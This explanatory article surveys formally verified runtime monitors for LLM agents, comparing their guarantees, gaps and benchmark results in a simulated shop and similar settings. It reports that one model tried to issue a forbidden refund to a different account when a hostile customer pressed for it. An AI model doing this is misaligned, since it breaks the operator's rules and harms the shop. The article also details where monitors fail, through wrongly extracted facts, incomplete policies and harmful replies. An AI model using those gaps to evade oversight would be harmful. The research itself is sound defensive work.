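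*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, whose rules can specify the sequence of an agent's tool calls. One rule allows the agent to look up an order only after it has identified the user, and only if that user owns the order. Rules can also query the shop's database, for instance to require that a refund go to the original payment method or to a gift card.

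Agent-C checks each call while the language model is generating it. It translates the rules, the calls so far and the proposed call into logic, and uses the solver Z3 to check whether some continuation could still satisfy all the rules. If Z3 doesn't confirm this, Agent-C discards the call and has the model try again. Kamath and colleagues prove that every call the procedure returns leaves such a continuation possible, assuming that no other process changes the database in the meantime.

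The guarantee is weaker for rules that require a later action, such as "after opening a file, close it". If the agent stops before closing the file, Agent-C ends the run in an error state, and the theorem about complete runs covers only runs that end normally.

The tests used a simulated shop. The first two columns of figures show how often agents followed all the rules without Agent-C. With Agent-C, the rate was 100 percent in every case.

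| Model | Followed the rules, ordinary customers | Followed the rules, hostile customers | Completed tasks within the rules, without and with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 38% | 71% | 26%, 53% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 71% | 71%, 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 24% | 77%, 80% |

Only 17 tasks had hostile customers, but the drop for Claude Sonnet 4.5 is still striking. In one, a customer insisted on a refund to a different account, and the model tried to issue it although its prompt forbade this.

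Kamath and colleagues also wrote the same policies in AgentSpec's language for agents running on three Qwen models. The agents followed the rules in only 65 to 86 percent of ordinary tasks. The researchers partly attribute this to the fact that systems like AgentSpec can't express conditions on the tools' data, such as which card paid for an order.

### LeanGuard: a proof about the checker

A monitor is a program too, and a mistake in it could let a forbidden call through. Sankar and colleagues address this in LeanGuard by writing both the policies and the checker in Lean, a language for both proofs and programs. LeanGuard allows a call only if at least one of a policy's permits applies, every relevant requirement holds, no prohibition applies, and the check runs without error. Missing data counts as an error, so LeanGuard refuses the call. Rules can also refer to past actions, for example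 by requiring the agent to read an order before changing it.

The researchers defined the meaning of these rules separately in temporal logic and proved that the checker's decisions always match that definition. In practice, this guarantee depends on the software that reads the databases reporting their contents faithfully and on every call that matters passing through the monitor. As with other shields, the shop can retrain or replace the model without a new proof. But if the shop forgot to require that refunds be positive, LeanGuard would enforce the faulty rule as written.

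Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the shop, airline and telephone company in τ²-bench and tested five Qwen models. Without LeanGuard, the models made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed data. With it they made none, as the theorem predicts, so the effect on task completion is more informative. The share of completed tasks fell from 72.7 to 68.9 percent when refusals gave no reason. It fell only to 70.9 percent when refusals named the broken rule and included a hint, and that smaller drop could be due to chance.

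Lean can also search for a similar call and prove that the policy allows it. For example, when an account has used 60 units of a budget of 100, Lean can change a request for 70 to one for 40 if the task permits a smaller amount. In an offline test on 252 refusals caused by wrong values in the call, this search found a provably allowed alternative for 88. The agents never received these suggestions.

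### When a language model supplies the facts

A check on the refund amount can read the number directly from the tool call. Other rules depend on facts in a conversation, which several systems use a language model to extract. These systems' proofs then apply only to the facts as the model extracted them.

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes both a policy function in Python and a contract for it. The contract specifies the conditions the inputs must meet and what must then be true of the output. The verifier Nagini then tries to prove that the function meets the contract, and if the proof fails, the language model tries again. For the shop, the contract could require the function to refuse any unapproved refund that would bring the total above $100. But at run time, a language model fills in the function's inputs. If it reports a $600 refund as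 $60, the proved function may allow it. The contract can also be wrong, so Miculicich and colleagues say that a user has to check it.

VeriGuard blocked every attack in a test where attackers tried to misdirect agents. Attacks on undefended agents had average success rates of 50 to 64 percent. A language model acting as a judge also blocked every attack, but the agents it guarded completed fewer tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's components one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added formal verification, so the test gives little evidence of what the proof contributed. In another test, on websites where some users may not perform certain actions, VeriGuard with GPT-4o missed 1 percent of the forbidden actions, even though its policy code was verified.

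In *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, Winston, Winston and Just (2026) translated an airline's policy into logic. Before each tool call, a language model extracts the relevant facts, and the solver Z3 checks whether the call is consistent with them and the policy. Consistency is a weak test if the policy is incomplete. One automatic translation allowed cancellations within 24 hours of booking but didn't forbid later ones. A cancellation three days after booking contradicted nothing in the logic, so the solver allowed it. The translation needed an explicit ban on cancellations that meet none of the listed conditions.

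If the model fails to extract a fact, the effect is similar, because the solver may choose any value that makes the call acceptable. LeanGuard refuses the call in that situation. After Winston and colleagues corrected their policy by hand, the share of data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29 percent. Some of these may have been mistakes that broke no rule, but the rate is still far above zero, the rate for a system that reads its facts from trusted records.

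### What a permitted call can still do

The proofs for systems like LeanGuard show that no call that fails the check reaches a tool through the monitor. They don't cover what an allowed call does afterwards. LeanGuard can't determine what a general shell command (a text instruction to the operating system) will do, so it refuses all of them. When Sankar and colleagues allowed agents only to read data in a security test, the success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, largely because many of those tasks required changing data.

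*Soteria* (2026) verifies an agent's whole plan before the plan runs. Each tool has a contract that specifies what must be true before a call and what will be true afterwards. The verifier uses these contracts to check that every possible run of the plan obeys the policy and that the plan can't get stuck. The contracts serve as a small model of the environment. If the refund tool's contract specifies that the money reaches the customer but the database contains an old account number, the plan can pass verification and the refund can still go to the wrong account.

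A check on tool calls doesn't cover an agent's replies, which are also actions. For example, an agent that isn't allowed to issue a refund can still promise one. Among attacks on customer-service and travel agents where the harm was in the reply itself, 30.2 percent succeeded with LeanGuard, compared with 41.0 percent without it.

Some rules are also hard to express in code. Hong and colleagues examined 126 requirements for an airline agent, an in-car assistant and a medical-records assistant, and judged that code could enforce 93 of them, nearly all with simple checks. The rest concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common sense. One example is "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it." A designer could block the compensation tool until the customer types the exact word "compensation", but this would also block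 compensation for a customer who writes "I want my money back".

The shop faces the same choice if it wants to refund only damaged goods. It can require an employee to confirm the damage, and the monitor can then prove that no refund goes out without that confirmation. If a language model judges the damage from the customer's photograph instead, the monitor can prove only that the model answered "damaged" before each refund.
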